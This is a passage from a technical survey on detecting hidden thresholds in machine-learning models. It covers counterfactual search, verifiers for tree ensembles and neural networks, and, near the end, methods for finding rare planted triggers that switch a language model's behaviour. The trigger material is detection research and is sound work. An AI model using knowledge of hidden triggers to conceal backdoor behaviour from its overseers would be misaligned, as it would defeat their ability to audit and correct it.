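With a cutoff of 0.5 or 0.9, the search stops at the threshold. With a cutoff of 0.3, it stops at 5, where the output crosses 0.3 on the gentle slope, before reaching the jump. With a cutoff of 0.99, the output rises by 0.6 at the threshold without changing class, so the search continues to 9.5. One way to avoid this is to search for the nearest input whose output differs from the straight-line forecast by more than a set margin. With a margin of 0.2, that search stops at 7.99.

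The search also misses anything beyond its radius. Starting from x1 = 5, a search limited to 2 units finds nothing, and neither does one that keeps every feature within its training range.

With several features, the number of queries needed depends heavily on where the search starts. In Example B, the nearest counterfactual to (5, 5) is at the corner (8, 8), 4.24 units away. Only 0.7% of a circle of radius 5 around (5, 5) lies in the pocket, so sampling that circle takes about 430 queries for a 95% chance of a hit, compared with 74 for sampling the whole square at random. Around a training point at (7, 9), a circle of radius 1.5 reaches the pocket, and about 25 queries give the same chance. Searches should therefore start from training points with unusual values as well as from typical ones.

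### When do data support a counterfactual?

Laugel and colleagues, whose iris and half-moons examples appeared in the first section, call a counterfactual *justified* if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training point with the same predicted class without crossing a decision boundary. The model then presumably assigns both points to that class for similar reasons.

Nobody can check a continuous path with a finite number of queries, so Laugel and colleagues replace it with an *ε-chain*, a sequence of points from the counterfactual to the training point in which consecutive points are less than ε apart and every point has the same predicted class.

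In Example B with a cutoff of 0.5, every point in the corner is unjustified because no training point has a high prediction. But an unjustified pocket can still contain training data if the model misclassifies all of those points. Laugel and colleagues note that logistic regression never produces unjustified counterfactuals, yet its straight boundary continues through regions far from any data. The definition therefore identifies isolated pockets but not every hidden threshold.

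Laugel and colleagues want to improve explanations, so they treat unjustified counterfactuals as a defect. They give the example of a physician using a diagnostic tool, where an explanation that points to a case unlike any existing one would be useless or even dangerous. But someone looking for hidden thresholds wants these counterfactuals, so a method that filters them out would remove the cases they are trying to find.

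### Testing the neighbourhood of an input

Laugel and colleagues' test for unsupported pockets, *Local Risk Assessment*, works as follows for an input x:

1. Find the nearest training point that the model correctly assigns to a different class from x. Call it a₀. Draw a ball around x that just reaches a₀.
2. Sample n points evenly from the ball and query the model at each.
3. Keep the points with the same predicted class as a₀, and join any two that are less than ε apart. This divides them into groups. The group that contains a₀ is justified.
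4. The other groups may connect to a different training point, or to a₀ by a path that leaves the ball. To check, find the next-nearest correctly classified training point of that class, sample the shell between its distance and the previous one, and join the new points to the groups they touch.
5. Repeat step 4 with training points further and further away, until each remaining group has either connected to one or stopped growing. Groups that never connect are unjustified.

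The result is a yes-or-no answer to whether the ball contains any unjustified points, and a *risk*, which is the share of sampled counterfactuals in the ball that are unjustified.

In the half-moons example, x is a blue point and a₀ is a red one. The ball between them contains the red square from the first section, which is not connected to any red training point. When Laugel and colleagues used an existing counterfactual method, HCLS, to explain x, it returned a point inside this square.

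They then ran the test on four datasets, using a random forest of 200 trees for each, plus a support vector classifier for the Boston house prices. In a second experiment, they took only inputs with a risk of at least 25%, generated counterfactuals for them with three existing methods, and checked whether each counterfactual was justified. Growing Spheres searches for the closest counterfactual in straight-line distance, LORE changes as few features as possible, and HCLS searches for the most confident prediction of another class within a set distance.

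| Data and classifier | Inputs with an unjustified pocket nearby | Average risk | Unjustified results: HCLS | Growing Spheres | LORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, forest | 41% | 0.05% | 37% | 37% | 30% |
| Half-moons, forest | 37% | 7.0% | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| Boston, forest | 63% | 16.0% | 14% | 16% | 0% |
| Boston, support vector | 29% | 6.1% | 5% | 7% | 0% |
| Recidivism, forest | 81% | 26.6% | 6% | 6% | 2% |

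The average risk for iris is probably a misprint, because an average that low would leave hardly any inputs for the second experiment. The risk varied widely between inputs from the same dataset.

Unjustified pockets were therefore common in ordinary models with standard training, but they are not necessarily sharp transitions. Laugel and colleagues looked only at predicted classes, and a forest's prediction can change class when its vote moves from 49% to 51%. Comparing the scores on both sides of the boundary would show how large each change is.

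The three methods are poor at detecting pockets. Every input in the second experiment had a risk of at least 25%, so a random pick from the counterfactuals in the ball would be unjustified at least a quarter of the time. On the Boston and recidivism data, the methods returned unjustified counterfactuals much less often than that. Laugel and colleagues suggest that HCLS avoids them slightly better than Growing Spheres because confident predictions tend to lie further from x. Sampling the ball and keeping every counterfactual is a better way to find pockets than keeping only the one a method selects.

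The test also cannot find pockets outside the first ball, because it uses the later shells only to connect groups it has already found. In Examples A and B with a cutoff of 0.5, it cannot start, because the model puts all the training points in the same class and so a₀ does not exist. Any counterfactual in these examples is unjustified by definition, but finding one requires a different search.

### How the test depends on sample count and dimension

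If n is too small, every sample may miss a small pocket. Laugel and colleagues assume that the samples capture the whole boundary once n is large enough, and they checked this by increasing n until the risk hardly changed. But a stable risk is only weak evidence that n is large enough, because the risk would also be stable if every sample missed a tiny pocket.

The choice of ε matters just as much. If ε is larger than the gap between a pocket and a supported region of the same class, the chain crosses the gap and the pocket counts as justified. If ε is too small, a connected region breaks into pieces, and some pieces look like pockets. Laugel and colleagues set ε to the largest distance between any sampled point and its nearest neighbour. They advise repeating the procedure, since one stray point can make this value far too large.

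This choice works badly with many features. For 1,000 points in a ball of radius 1, the typical distance to the nearest neighbour is about 0.03 with two features, 0.5 with ten and 0.8 with thirty, and ε is larger still. A chain with steps of half the radius can cross almost any gap. Keeping the distance at 0.03 with ten features would take about 10¹⁵ points, and computing time grows with the square of the number of points. Laugel and colleagues present the test as a diagnostic for data with few features and leave high-dimensional data to future work.

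### Distance from the data

Measuring how far a counterfactual lies from the training data takes much less computation. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) proposes a score based on the nearest correctly classified training point of the counterfactual's class. The score is that point's distance from the counterfactual divided by its distance from its own nearest neighbour in the class. A value near 1 means that the counterfactual is about as close to the data as the data points are to each other. For one flower in the iris data, the counterfactual from Growing Spheres scored 0.82 and the one from HCLS scored 12.98. Across the test set, 87% of HCLS's counterfactuals scored below 3, and most of the others scored about 14.

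One can measure coverage in Examples A and B by the distance to the nearest training point of any class. If Example A has 1,000 training points evenly spaced from 0 to 6, they are 0.006 apart. The point x1 = 9 is 3 units beyond the last one, which is 500 times that spacing, so it scores 500. In Example B, with 1,000 training points, (9, 9) would score roughly 10.

A low score does not rule out a pocket, because a counterfactual can be close to the data and still have no path to it. In the same paper, a support vector classifier with a deliberately extreme setting produced two small regions without training points, and 17.8% of the counterfactuals were not connected to any training point of their class.

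Distance also becomes less informative as features are added. Suppose Example B had 28 more features that ran from 0 to 10 and did not affect the output. Two random inputs would then be about 22 units apart, and an extra gap of 2 units in x1 would lengthen that distance by less than 0.1, so the empty corner would no longer stand out. Two better options are to measure distance only in the features that the counterfactual changed, or to compare the number of training points in the corner with the number expected if the features were independent.

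### Counterfactual distance as a warning score

An *out-of-distribution detector* scores each input by how much it differs from the training data, usually so that a system can reject it or ask a person to look at it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* (Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2025) bases such a score on counterfactuals, drawing on earlier evidence that unfamiliar inputs tend to lie closer to a network's decision boundaries than familiar ones.

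One way to detect an unfamiliar input is to find a counterfactual for each class other than the predicted one, average the distances from the input to these counterfactuals, and divide by the input's distance from the average training example. A low result marks the input as unfamiliar. Calculating all distances in the network's second-to-last layer is faster than using the raw pixels and separated familiar from unfamiliar images better.

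On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, the detector was set to accept 95% of ordinary test images. It then wrongly accepted 14% of images from unrelated collections, compared with 50% for the best of eight other detectors. It did slightly worse than the best alternative on CIFAR-10, wrongly accepting 26% against 24%, and slightly better on a larger collection, with 34% against 35%. Scoring one image for CIFAR-100 took about 9 milliseconds.

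The assumption behind the score does not always suit hidden thresholds. In Example A with a cutoff of 0.5, the boundary is at 7.98. If the average training value is 3, exact distances in x1 give these scores:

| x1 | 6 | 9 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.71 |

The score flags 9 but rates 20 as more familiar than 6, even though 6 is in the training range. A simple check against the feature's maximum would flag both 9 and 20. The version that Stoica and colleagues tested would return no score here, because it takes its counterfactuals from the training data, where no example has a high prediction.

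Out-of-distribution scores generally measure whether an input is unusual, and most unusual inputs are not near a sharp transition. The scores are useful for judging whether data support a pocket after a search has found it, or for flagging inputs that might fall in one.

### Training the model again

If the data do not determine how a model behaves in some region, a second model trained on the same data may behave differently there. In Example A, a second model fits the range from 0 to 6 equally well but has no jump. At x1 = 9, it returns 0.38 and the first model returns 0.98, so one query to each model at that point distinguishes them.

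Disagreement between models does not by itself show a sharp transition. If one model continues with a slope of 0.02 and another levels off at 0.32, their predictions differ at x1 = 10 (0.40 and 0.32) even though neither jumps. Closely spaced queries distinguish this gradual drift from a jump. In Example A, the gap between the models grows from 0.004 at x1 = 7.9 to 0.596 at x1 = 8.1.

Another approach is to search directly for inputs on which models disagree. *DeepXplore* (2017) changes inputs to make several similar networks disagree while activating as many of their units as possible. It found thousands of wrong predictions on unusual inputs across 15 image, malware and other networks trained on five datasets. Some of the self-driving systems, for example, steered into guard rails. The method follows gradients, which would make the search harder in Example A because the two models have practically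 the same slope throughout the training range. Starting from random inputs across the whole range avoids this problem.

Agreement between retrained models is not proof that the data support their behaviour, because they can share an artefact. There are several ways for this to happen:

- Models of the same type fill gaps in the same way. The first section's decision tree, which puts its threshold halfway between samples at 3 and 7, may do so every time, whatever the random seed.
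- Models that start from the same pretrained weights can inherit the same jump, such as the one from the pair of ReLU units in the first section.
- The models may share code that prepares the inputs. If this code replaces every value above 8 with a fixed number, all of them jump at 8.

Repeating the same training many times helps little against such causes. If 95% of training runs produce the jump, there is a 77% chance that five new models will all have it. Changing the type of model, starting from new weights and rewriting the code that prepares the inputs is more informative. In the tree example, a neural network's output would probably rise gradually between 3 and 7, and the two models would disagree most just on either side of 5. All these checks require the training data and the means to train a model, which an outside auditor may not have.

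### Boundary-value exploration in software testing

Software testers have long checked programs on both sides of each point where the specified behaviour changes. *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (2020) extends this to programs with incomplete or missing specifications, where testers must first find the boundaries. Testers must do the same for a trained model, because no document lists its thresholds.

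Dobslaw, Feldt and de Oliveira Neto (2022), in *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection*, automate the search with a tool called AutoBVA. It ranks pairs of inputs by the *program difference quotient*,

PDQ(a, b) = (distance between the outputs) / (distance between a and b).

For a model with numerical inputs and outputs, this is the steepness between two points, and its upper limit over all pairs is the smallest valid Lipschitz constant.

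AutoBVA picks random starting points and searches near each one. One version of the search compares the starting point with its immediate neighbours. The other, *boundary crossing search*, changes one input in one direction by larger and larger steps until the output changes, then narrows down the location of the change much as bisection does. On a function that constructs calendar dates, the results fell into 11 groups of similar boundaries. In ten minutes, boundary crossing search covered 7.5 of these groups on average and the neighbour comparison covered 5. On a function that classifies body mass index, the neighbour comparison did slightly better.

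Several of the boundaries were surprising, and many of these involved extreme inputs. For a height of 1 cm, raising the weight from 0 to 1 kg changed the class from underweight to severely obese. In the date function, increasing a year of about 758 trillion by one produced an unrelated date with the opposite sign. The journal version, *Automated black-box boundary value detection*, extended the tests to more than 600 functions and reports another boundary that revealed a mismatch between the Julia programming language and its documentation.

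AutoBVA reaches such inputs because it samples numbers of every length about equally often, which helps in out-of-range regions, where nobody knows how far to look. Suppose x1 can be any whole number up to about a billion, and a model behaves unusually only when x1 is between 8 and 10. Ordinary random sampling would hit those values about three times in a billion queries, while sampling by the number of binary digits would hit them about once in 80.

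Empty combinations are harder, because boundary crossing search changes only one input at a time. A search that starts at (5, 5) in Example B can never enter the pocket. A search from a random start crosses the pocket's edge at most one time in ten, so a 95% chance of crossing it at least once takes at least 29 searches of several queries each. Random sampling detects the pocket with 74 queries but doesn't locate its edge.

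Another weakness of ranking pairs by steepness alone is that it favours the steepest boundaries, which may be ordinary. *SETBVE* (Akbarova, Dobslaw and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by dividing possible boundary pairs into cells according to properties of their inputs and outputs. It keeps the best pair in each cell and directs the search towards cells with few results. On ten functions with whole-number inputs, it filled 37 to 82 percentage points more of the cells than AutoBVA. It was also still finding new boundaries after ten minutes, whereas AutoBVA usually stopped improving after about 30 seconds. For hidden thresholds, distance from the training data would be a natural property to add, because it would keep the search looking in regions the data don't cover, even if the steepest boundaries were elsewhere.

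Similar tools exist for neural networks. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020) describes a tool that collects pairs of similar inputs that make a network behave differently, and keeps the pairs far from one another so that they cover more of the boundary. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) uses a network's output probabilities to steer the search towards chosen boundaries instead of relying on random changes.

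These searches can return more boundaries than anyone can inspect. For a function that calculates body mass index, AutoBVA's runs produced 227,899 different pairs, which Dobslaw and colleagues grouped into five clusters by the similarity of their outputs. With a trained model, one can also sort the pairs by their distance from the training data and retrain only to check the farthest ones.

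## What can be learned by analysing the model's own structure?

Sampling can find a hidden threshold but can't show that none exists, because a small enough region can be missed by any number of queries. Someone with access to the model's split points or weights can prove that the output stays within certain limits for every input in a region, including inputs that nobody has queried. How hard this is depends on the type of model.

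### Listing the thresholds of a tree ensemble

A decision tree whose leaves predict constants can change its output only at its splits. Collecting the split values for each feature across an ensemble of such trees therefore gives every possible threshold. These values divide the input space into boxes within which the output is constant, so one query per box gives the model's output everywhere.

For the three voting trees in the first section that behave like Example B, the list contains only x1 = 8 and x2 = 8, which divide the input space into four cells. One query in each cell, at (5, 5), (9, 5), (5, 9) and (9, 9), returns low, low, low and high. These results locate the pocket exactly and prove that there is no other.

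The list of splits is useful even before anyone queries the model. Ordinary training places splits between training samples, so a split at x1 = 8 in a model whose data end at 6 suggests that someone edited the model or trained it on other data. Counting the training points in each cell shows which combinations of input ranges contain no training data.

The difficulty is the number of cells, which is (k + 1)^d for d features with k thresholds each. With ten thresholds per feature, two features give 121 cells, six give about 1.8 million and thirty give about 1.7 × 10³¹. With many features, almost every cell is empty, and finding the ones with unusual outputs requires a method that doesn't check every cell.

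### Proofs for large ensembles

In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019), Chen, Zhang and colleagues look for the smallest change to an input that alters its predicted class. For a single tree, their algorithm takes time proportional to the tree's size. For ensembles the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They represent an ensemble as a graph in which each leaf is a node, and an edge joins two leaves from different trees if their boxes (the regions of inputs that reach them) overlap. If every two boxes in a set overlap, all of them share a common point. A set of mutually joined leaves, one from each tree, therefore corresponds to a cell that some input can reach.

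Their algorithm improves its answer in stages, so the user can stop it at any time and keep a valid lower bound on the distance. Practical counterfactual searches don't guarantee such a bound. On models trained on ten datasets, the algorithm was hundreds of times faster than an exact method based on integer programming, and it gave tight bounds for boosted ensembles with hundreds of deep trees. The bound covers only the surroundings of one input, so finding a distant pocket requires a different analysis.

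*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) treats verification as a general optimisation problem, such as finding the highest output over a chosen region. Adding up each tree's highest leaf value in that region gives a quick upper bound. In the three-tree example, at most one tree votes "high" when x2 is below 8, so the majority is always "low".

The quick bound is too high when no input can reach the highest leaf of every tree. If one tree adds 0.3 only where x1 exceeds 8 and another adds 0.3 only where x1 is below 7, the bound is 0.6 but no input gets more than 0.3. A search over leaf combinations can find the true maximum. Veritas, a search algorithm by Devos and colleagues, returned exact answers more often than earlier methods and gave tighter bounds when it could not finish.

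Another approach is to write the model and the property as one logical formula and give it to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019) does this for boosted ensembles with hundreds of trees, and the solver returns either a proof or a counterexample. In those experiments, a confident prediction was not a good sign of robustness, so a score of 0.98 doesn't mean that the nearest threshold is far away.

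Verification time depends on more than the number of trees. In a vehicle-collision task, *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) found that random forests took much longer to verify than boosted ensembles with the same settings. Forests trained on noisy data took longer still, probably because their branches were longer and allowed more combinations of paths. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) trains ensembles so that they can be verified efficiently.

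### Reading an additive model

An *additive model* is a sum of curves, one for each feature:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d).

*DNAMite* (2024) calls additive models *glass-box* models because simple plots describe them completely. *Explainable boosting machines* are additive models that build their curves from boosted trees. The plotted curve of an additive model is part of the model itself, so it shows every jump at full height, whereas a partial dependence plot averages over data points and can shrink a jump.

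An additive model can't represent a pocket like the one in Example B, where raising x1 from 5 to 9 adds nothing when x2 is 5 but adds 0.6 when x2 is 9. In an additive model, the two increases must be equal. Models that add terms for pairs of features can represent the pocket, which then appears in the plot for x1 and x2.

A risk model usually adds up log-odds, however, and converts the sum to a probability with the logistic function. This conversion can produce a pocket even without pair terms. If β₀ is −7.5 and both curves rise by 5 at a value of 8, the probabilities are:

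| Features above 8 | Neither | One | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −7.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| Probability | 0.0006 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

Both steps are visible in the curves, and each can have plenty of data on either side even if no training point has both features above 8. A reader has to add the steps together to notice the pocket.

### Jumps in medical risk curves

In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) found real jumps in such curves by fitting tree-based additive models to the death rates of hospital patients. In pneumonia data from 1989, the risk of death rises abruptly as systolic blood pressure falls below 80 mmHg. It also climbs steeply as blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, rises from 30 to 40 mg/dL, and then levels off. In early intensive-care data, the risk jumps at ages 50, 55 and 60.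 Those three jumps are smoother in later data from the same hospital, but a rise at age 80 remains.

Lengerich and colleagues attribute these patterns to treatment rules based on round numbers. A patient's underlying risk probably changes smoothly, but the treatment changes at a threshold, and so does the death rate. *Neural Additive Models* (2020), which uses a small neural network for each curve, gives the same explanation for jumps at blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225. The risk climbs towards each of these values and drops a little beyond it. The same paper says that a fall in risk near a bilirubin level of 35 needs further investigation, so the reason for a feature isn't always clear from the curve.

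Lengerich and colleagues test a jump by comparing how probable the observed outcomes are under the fitted curve with how probable they are under a version that has a straight line in place of the jump. This requires outcomes from patients near the threshold, so the test would not work for a jump like the one in Example A, where there are no outcomes.

The plots also help readers judge the sparse ends of a curve. Each tick on the horizontal axis stands for ten patients, and a shaded band shows the 95% confidence interval, which comes from refitting the model to resampled data. A jump has little support where there are few ticks and the band is wide. The band is less useful beyond the last patient, because every refitted tree curve stays flat at the level of its last leaf, so the band should keep roughly the same width there.

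### Bounding the output of a ReLU network

A neural network has no list of thresholds to read, but its ReLU units switch on and off at definite places. A network with one input and two units shows how a verifier uses this:

r(x) = 0.6·[relu(50(x − 8)) − relu(50(x − 8) − 1)],

where relu(z) = max(0, z). The output is 0 up to x = 8, rises to 0.6 at x = 8.02 and stays there. The aim is to find limits on r(x) for x between 6 and 10 without sampling. The simplest method, *interval bounds*, passes a range through the network one step at a time:

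1. 50(x − 8) lies between −100 and 100, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 100.
2. 50(x − 8) − 1 lies between −101 and 99, so the second unit's output lies between 0 and 99.
3. The difference lies between 0 − 99 and 100 − 0. Multiplying by 0.6 gives −59.4 to 60.

These limits are correct but about 200 times as wide as the true range. The third step pairs the highest output of one unit with the lowest output of the other, although both depend on the same x and can't take those values together.

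*Linear bounds* account for that dependence by placing one straight line above each unit's output and another below it, then adding up the lines instead of the ranges. With the best choice of lines, the limits here are −29.7 to 30.3, half as wide as before.

*Branch and bound* divides the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. Dividing at x = 8 and x = 8.02, where the two units switch on, leaves three cases:

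| x | 6 to 8 | 8 to 8.02 | 8.02 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units that are on | None | First | Both |
| r(x) | 0 | 30(x − 8) | 0.6 |
| Slope | 0 | 30 | 0 |

The network's output is a straight line in each case, so the limits are exact. The output ranges from 0 to 0.6 and the steepest slope is 30. A network with 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, but branch and bound drops a case as soon as its limits are enough to answer the question. In this example, dividing once at x = 8 is enough for linear bounds to give the exact range.

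*Mixed-integer programming* represents each unit's state by a variable a that is either 0 or 1. If z is the unit's input, with known limits l and u, its output y must satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. A standard solver can then find the network's highest or lowest output exactly, although the time may grow exponentially with the number of units. SMT-style tools treat each unit's on/off state as a logical choice and record combinations they find to be impossible. In r(x), the second unit can't be on while the first is off, so such a tool would rule out that combination once and never try it again.

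### How to state "no sharp transition here"

A verifier needs a region and a condition on the output. In the usual format, the user describes a counterexample, such as "x1 is between 6 and 10 and the output is above 0.5". The verifier then finds such an input, proves that none exists, or runs out of time. There are several ways to phrase the absence of a sharp transition:

- *A fixed range.* The output stays between 0.2 and 0.5 throughout the region. This is the easiest condition to check, but a gradual rise also breaks it.
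- *A forecast.* The output stays within 0.1 of the line 0.2 + 0.02·x1. This allows for the trend in the training data, but a slow drift away from the line still counts as a violation.
- *Pairs of inputs.* For all x and x′ in the region that are at most w apart, |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ h. This is the definition of a sharp transition turned into a condition.

The third version needs values for h and w. With h = 0.3 and w = 0.1, the ramp r(x) fails, because its output differs by 0.6 between x = 8 and x = 8.02. The gradually rising function from earlier sections, whose slope never exceeds 0.17, passes. With w = 0.005, the ramp passes too, because its output changes by at most 0.15 over an interval of that width. So w must be at least as large as the widest change that should count as sharp.

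Comparing pairs means analysing two copies of the network at once. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the competition's first specification language could not express properties of this kind, but that its successor, VNN-LIB 2.0, which appeared in 2026, can. Checking a forecast is more established. One of the competition's benchmarks tests whether an aircraft-taxiing network stays within a margin of a linear model, and nine tools solved all 60 instances.

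The user must also choose where the region ends. A proof for x1 up to 10 does not cover x1 = 11. This is less of a problem for a tree ensemble, because its outermost cells extend without limit.

### What current verifiers can handle

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track. The difficulty varies greatly between tasks:

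| Task | Inputs | Region checked | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | Part of the input space | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 2–6 | Entire bounded state space | 12 of 12 |
| Stability of a drone controller | 6 | Rings around a target state | 80 of 80 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 3,072 | Small changes to one image | 160 of 200 |
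| Image classifiers chosen to be hard | Thousands | Small changes to one image | 38 of 60 |

The first three rows most closely resemble the search for a hidden threshold, because the regions are large and need not lie near any data. The collision networks have 300 units each, and the time limit was about two minutes per instance. When researchers first verified these properties, the runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. A proof covering a whole region is therefore realistic for models with a handful of features and a few hundred units.

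A problem with few inputs can still be hard. Two tools solved all 80 instances of the drone task, but no other tool solved more than nine. The image results are proofs about inputs very close to real pictures, so they don't rule out a threshold further away. Larger regions are harder to check because more units can be either on or off within them. The scores on the image tasks may also understate what the tools can do, because the benchmark organisers removed many easy instances.

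SobolBox, one of the entrants, shows how a thorough search differs from a proof. It samples the region, refines the highest and lowest outputs it finds, and reports that a property holds if those outputs don't violate it. Its developer describes such verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 55 of its results that year as incorrect or missing a valid counterexample under the strict rules. In 2026 there were two such results.

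Tools that do attempt proofs can also give wrong results, because of bugs and rounding errors. In 2026 the organisers counted 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. Some of the benchmarks are designed to catch such errors. *SoundnessBench*, for example, contains hidden counterexamples that standard gradient-based searches have trouble finding, so if a tool reports a proof where one of these exists, the result is wrong. For an important property, it makes sense to run two unrelated verifiers and to check any counterexample they return by running the model on it.

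### Lipschitz bounds

An upper limit on a network's slope also rules out sharp transitions. For example, if the Lipschitz constant is below 3 over a region, the output cannot change by 0.3 between inputs 0.1 apart.

The easy way to bound the constant is to multiply the sizes of the weights along each route through the network and add up the results. For r(x), this gives 50 × 0.6 + 50 × 0.6 = 60, twice the true value of 30, because it ignores that the second unit subtracts from the first. In deep networks, such errors can multiply. A factor of two at each of ten layers would make the bound 1,024 times too high. The bound would then be far above 3 even for a network with no sharp transition, so it could not be used to rule one out.

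Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that even approximating it is intractable under a standard assumption about computational difficulty. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) nevertheless computes it exactly with mixed-integer programming, which usually takes far less time than the worst case. A *local* constant applies only to a chosen region. For r(x), it is 0 between 6 and 8 and 30 between 6 and 10, so comparing regions also helps locate the threshold.

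*Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (Ebihara, Dai and colleagues, 2023) uses optimisation to compute an upper bound on a network's local Lipschitz constant around a chosen input, and a test that can confirm when the bound is exact. The calculation becomes intractable for networks with hundreds of ReLU units, so the method first replaces the network with a smaller one that behaves identically near that input. The smaller network may lose thresholds outside that neighbourhood, so it is unsuitable for finding distant thresholds.

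### Models with built-in limits

One can also train a model to obey a limit by design, instead of checking a finished model. The output of a *monotone* model never decreases as a feature increases, or never increases if the feature should lower it. One way to make a neural network monotone is to allow only non-negative weights and increasing activation functions.

Monotonicity makes a jump much easier to find, although it does not rule one out. Examples A and B both jump, yet both are monotone, since neither output ever falls when a feature rises. In any box, an increasing model has its lowest output at the corner where every feature is lowest and its highest at the opposite corner. Two queries therefore give the exact range of the output, however many features there are. In Example B, the corners (0, 0) and (10, 10) return 0.2 and 0.8, so the output changes somewhere between them. A query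 at (10, 7) returns 0.2, so the output must be flat wherever x2 is at most 7. In Example A, the outputs at 6 and 10 are 0.32 and 1.00, and bisection can show whether that rise is gradual or sudden.

The constraint makes a model less accurate where the real relationship is not monotone. In Lengerich and colleagues' pneumonia data, the risk of death falls once serum creatinine, a sign of kidney failure, exceeds 5 mg/dL. A model whose predicted risk must rise with creatinine can't reproduce this fall, so it will predict those patients' outcomes less well. It may still be a safer guide to treatment, because the fall probably reflects the intensive care these patients received.

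A Lipschitz limit prevents sharp transitions, including correct ones. If the true risk jumps by 0.6 at one point and the model's slope can't exceed 0.1, the model needs a distance of 6 to make the same rise. If that rise is centred on the jump, the model is wrong by up to 0.3, and by 0.15 on average over that distance. The usual way to enforce a limit makes this worse, because it keeps the easily computed upper bound on the slope below the limit during training. For r(x), that bound is twice the true slope, so a limit of 30 would restrict a ramp like r(x) to a slope of 15.

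*Certified training* prepares image classifiers so that verifiers can prove that small pixel changes don't alter the class. Its results give some idea of how much accuracy is lost in practice when a model's sensitivity is limited. Ladner and colleagues list four such networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The two trained for changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range classify 84% and 85% of ordinary images correctly. For the two trained for changes of up to 8/255, accuracy is about 58%, and a verifier could prove the correct class for only about 35% of images. These networks limit changes near real images, so the figures don't show how much accuracy would be lost by limiting the slope everywhere, which depends on how steep the true relationship is.

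## How are rare switches in behaviour sought in language models?

A language model also returns an output for every possible input, but its input is text. It reads the text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary by how well that token would continue the text. Most of the methods described so far move an input by a small amount or sample each feature over its range, neither of which is possible with text.

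The smallest change to a text is to replace, add or remove one token, and there are no intermediate values between two tokens. Adding "not" to a question can correctly reverse the answer, so a large change in output after a small change in input is normal. Texts also have no numeric range that a grid could cover, and there are too many to test them all. A vocabulary of 48,262 tokens allows about 3 × 10¹⁴⁰ texts of 30 tokens.

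Training coverage is also harder to define. Most texts people write are new to the model, and it usually handles them well, so a text can be absent from the training data and still lie in a covered region. Coverage would have to mean similarity to the training texts, but a text can resemble them in topic and still differ in format, language or length.

A *trigger* is a rare phrase, format or context that switches a language model's behaviour. It is the counterpart of a hidden threshold. If someone planted the trigger, the training data may contain many examples of it, but it is still hidden from anyone who has not seen those examples.

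### Estimating the probability of a rare output

One approach is to estimate how likely a random text is to produce a given output, even if no such text has turned up. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the quantity as

Pr[M(x) = t], with x drawn from D,

where D is a chosen distribution of texts, M(x) is the token with the highest score after text x, and t is a target token. This is the share ε from the section on queries, and plain sampling needs about 3/ε texts to find an example.

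"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests four methods on small language models with one, two and four layers, using eight kinds of random text, such as English words or pieces of Python code. It measures the actual probabilities of tokens by running each model on about 4.3 billion texts of each kind. It then picks target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and allows each method roughly 65,536 runs of the model. With that many runs, plain sampling has a 0.7% chance of producing a token of probability 10⁻⁷ even once.

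Two of the methods use *importance sampling*. They draw texts from a distribution q that makes the target more common, and correct for this by weighting each hit by p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution. A text that is 1,000 times as likely under q as under p therefore counts as a thousandth of a hit. The first method uses gradients to find tokens that raise the target's score and makes each of them more frequent, independently of the others. This can fail if the score is high only for certain combinations of tokens, for example when the last two are the same. The second method takes a random walk through texts, changing one token at a time and favouring texts with a high target score, so it can find such combinations.

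The other two methods extrapolate from the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while producing an output. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The other, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits the final activations of each sampled text into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, much as interventional Shapley values splice two data points.

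The table gives the average loss of each method, where lower is better:

| Layers | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

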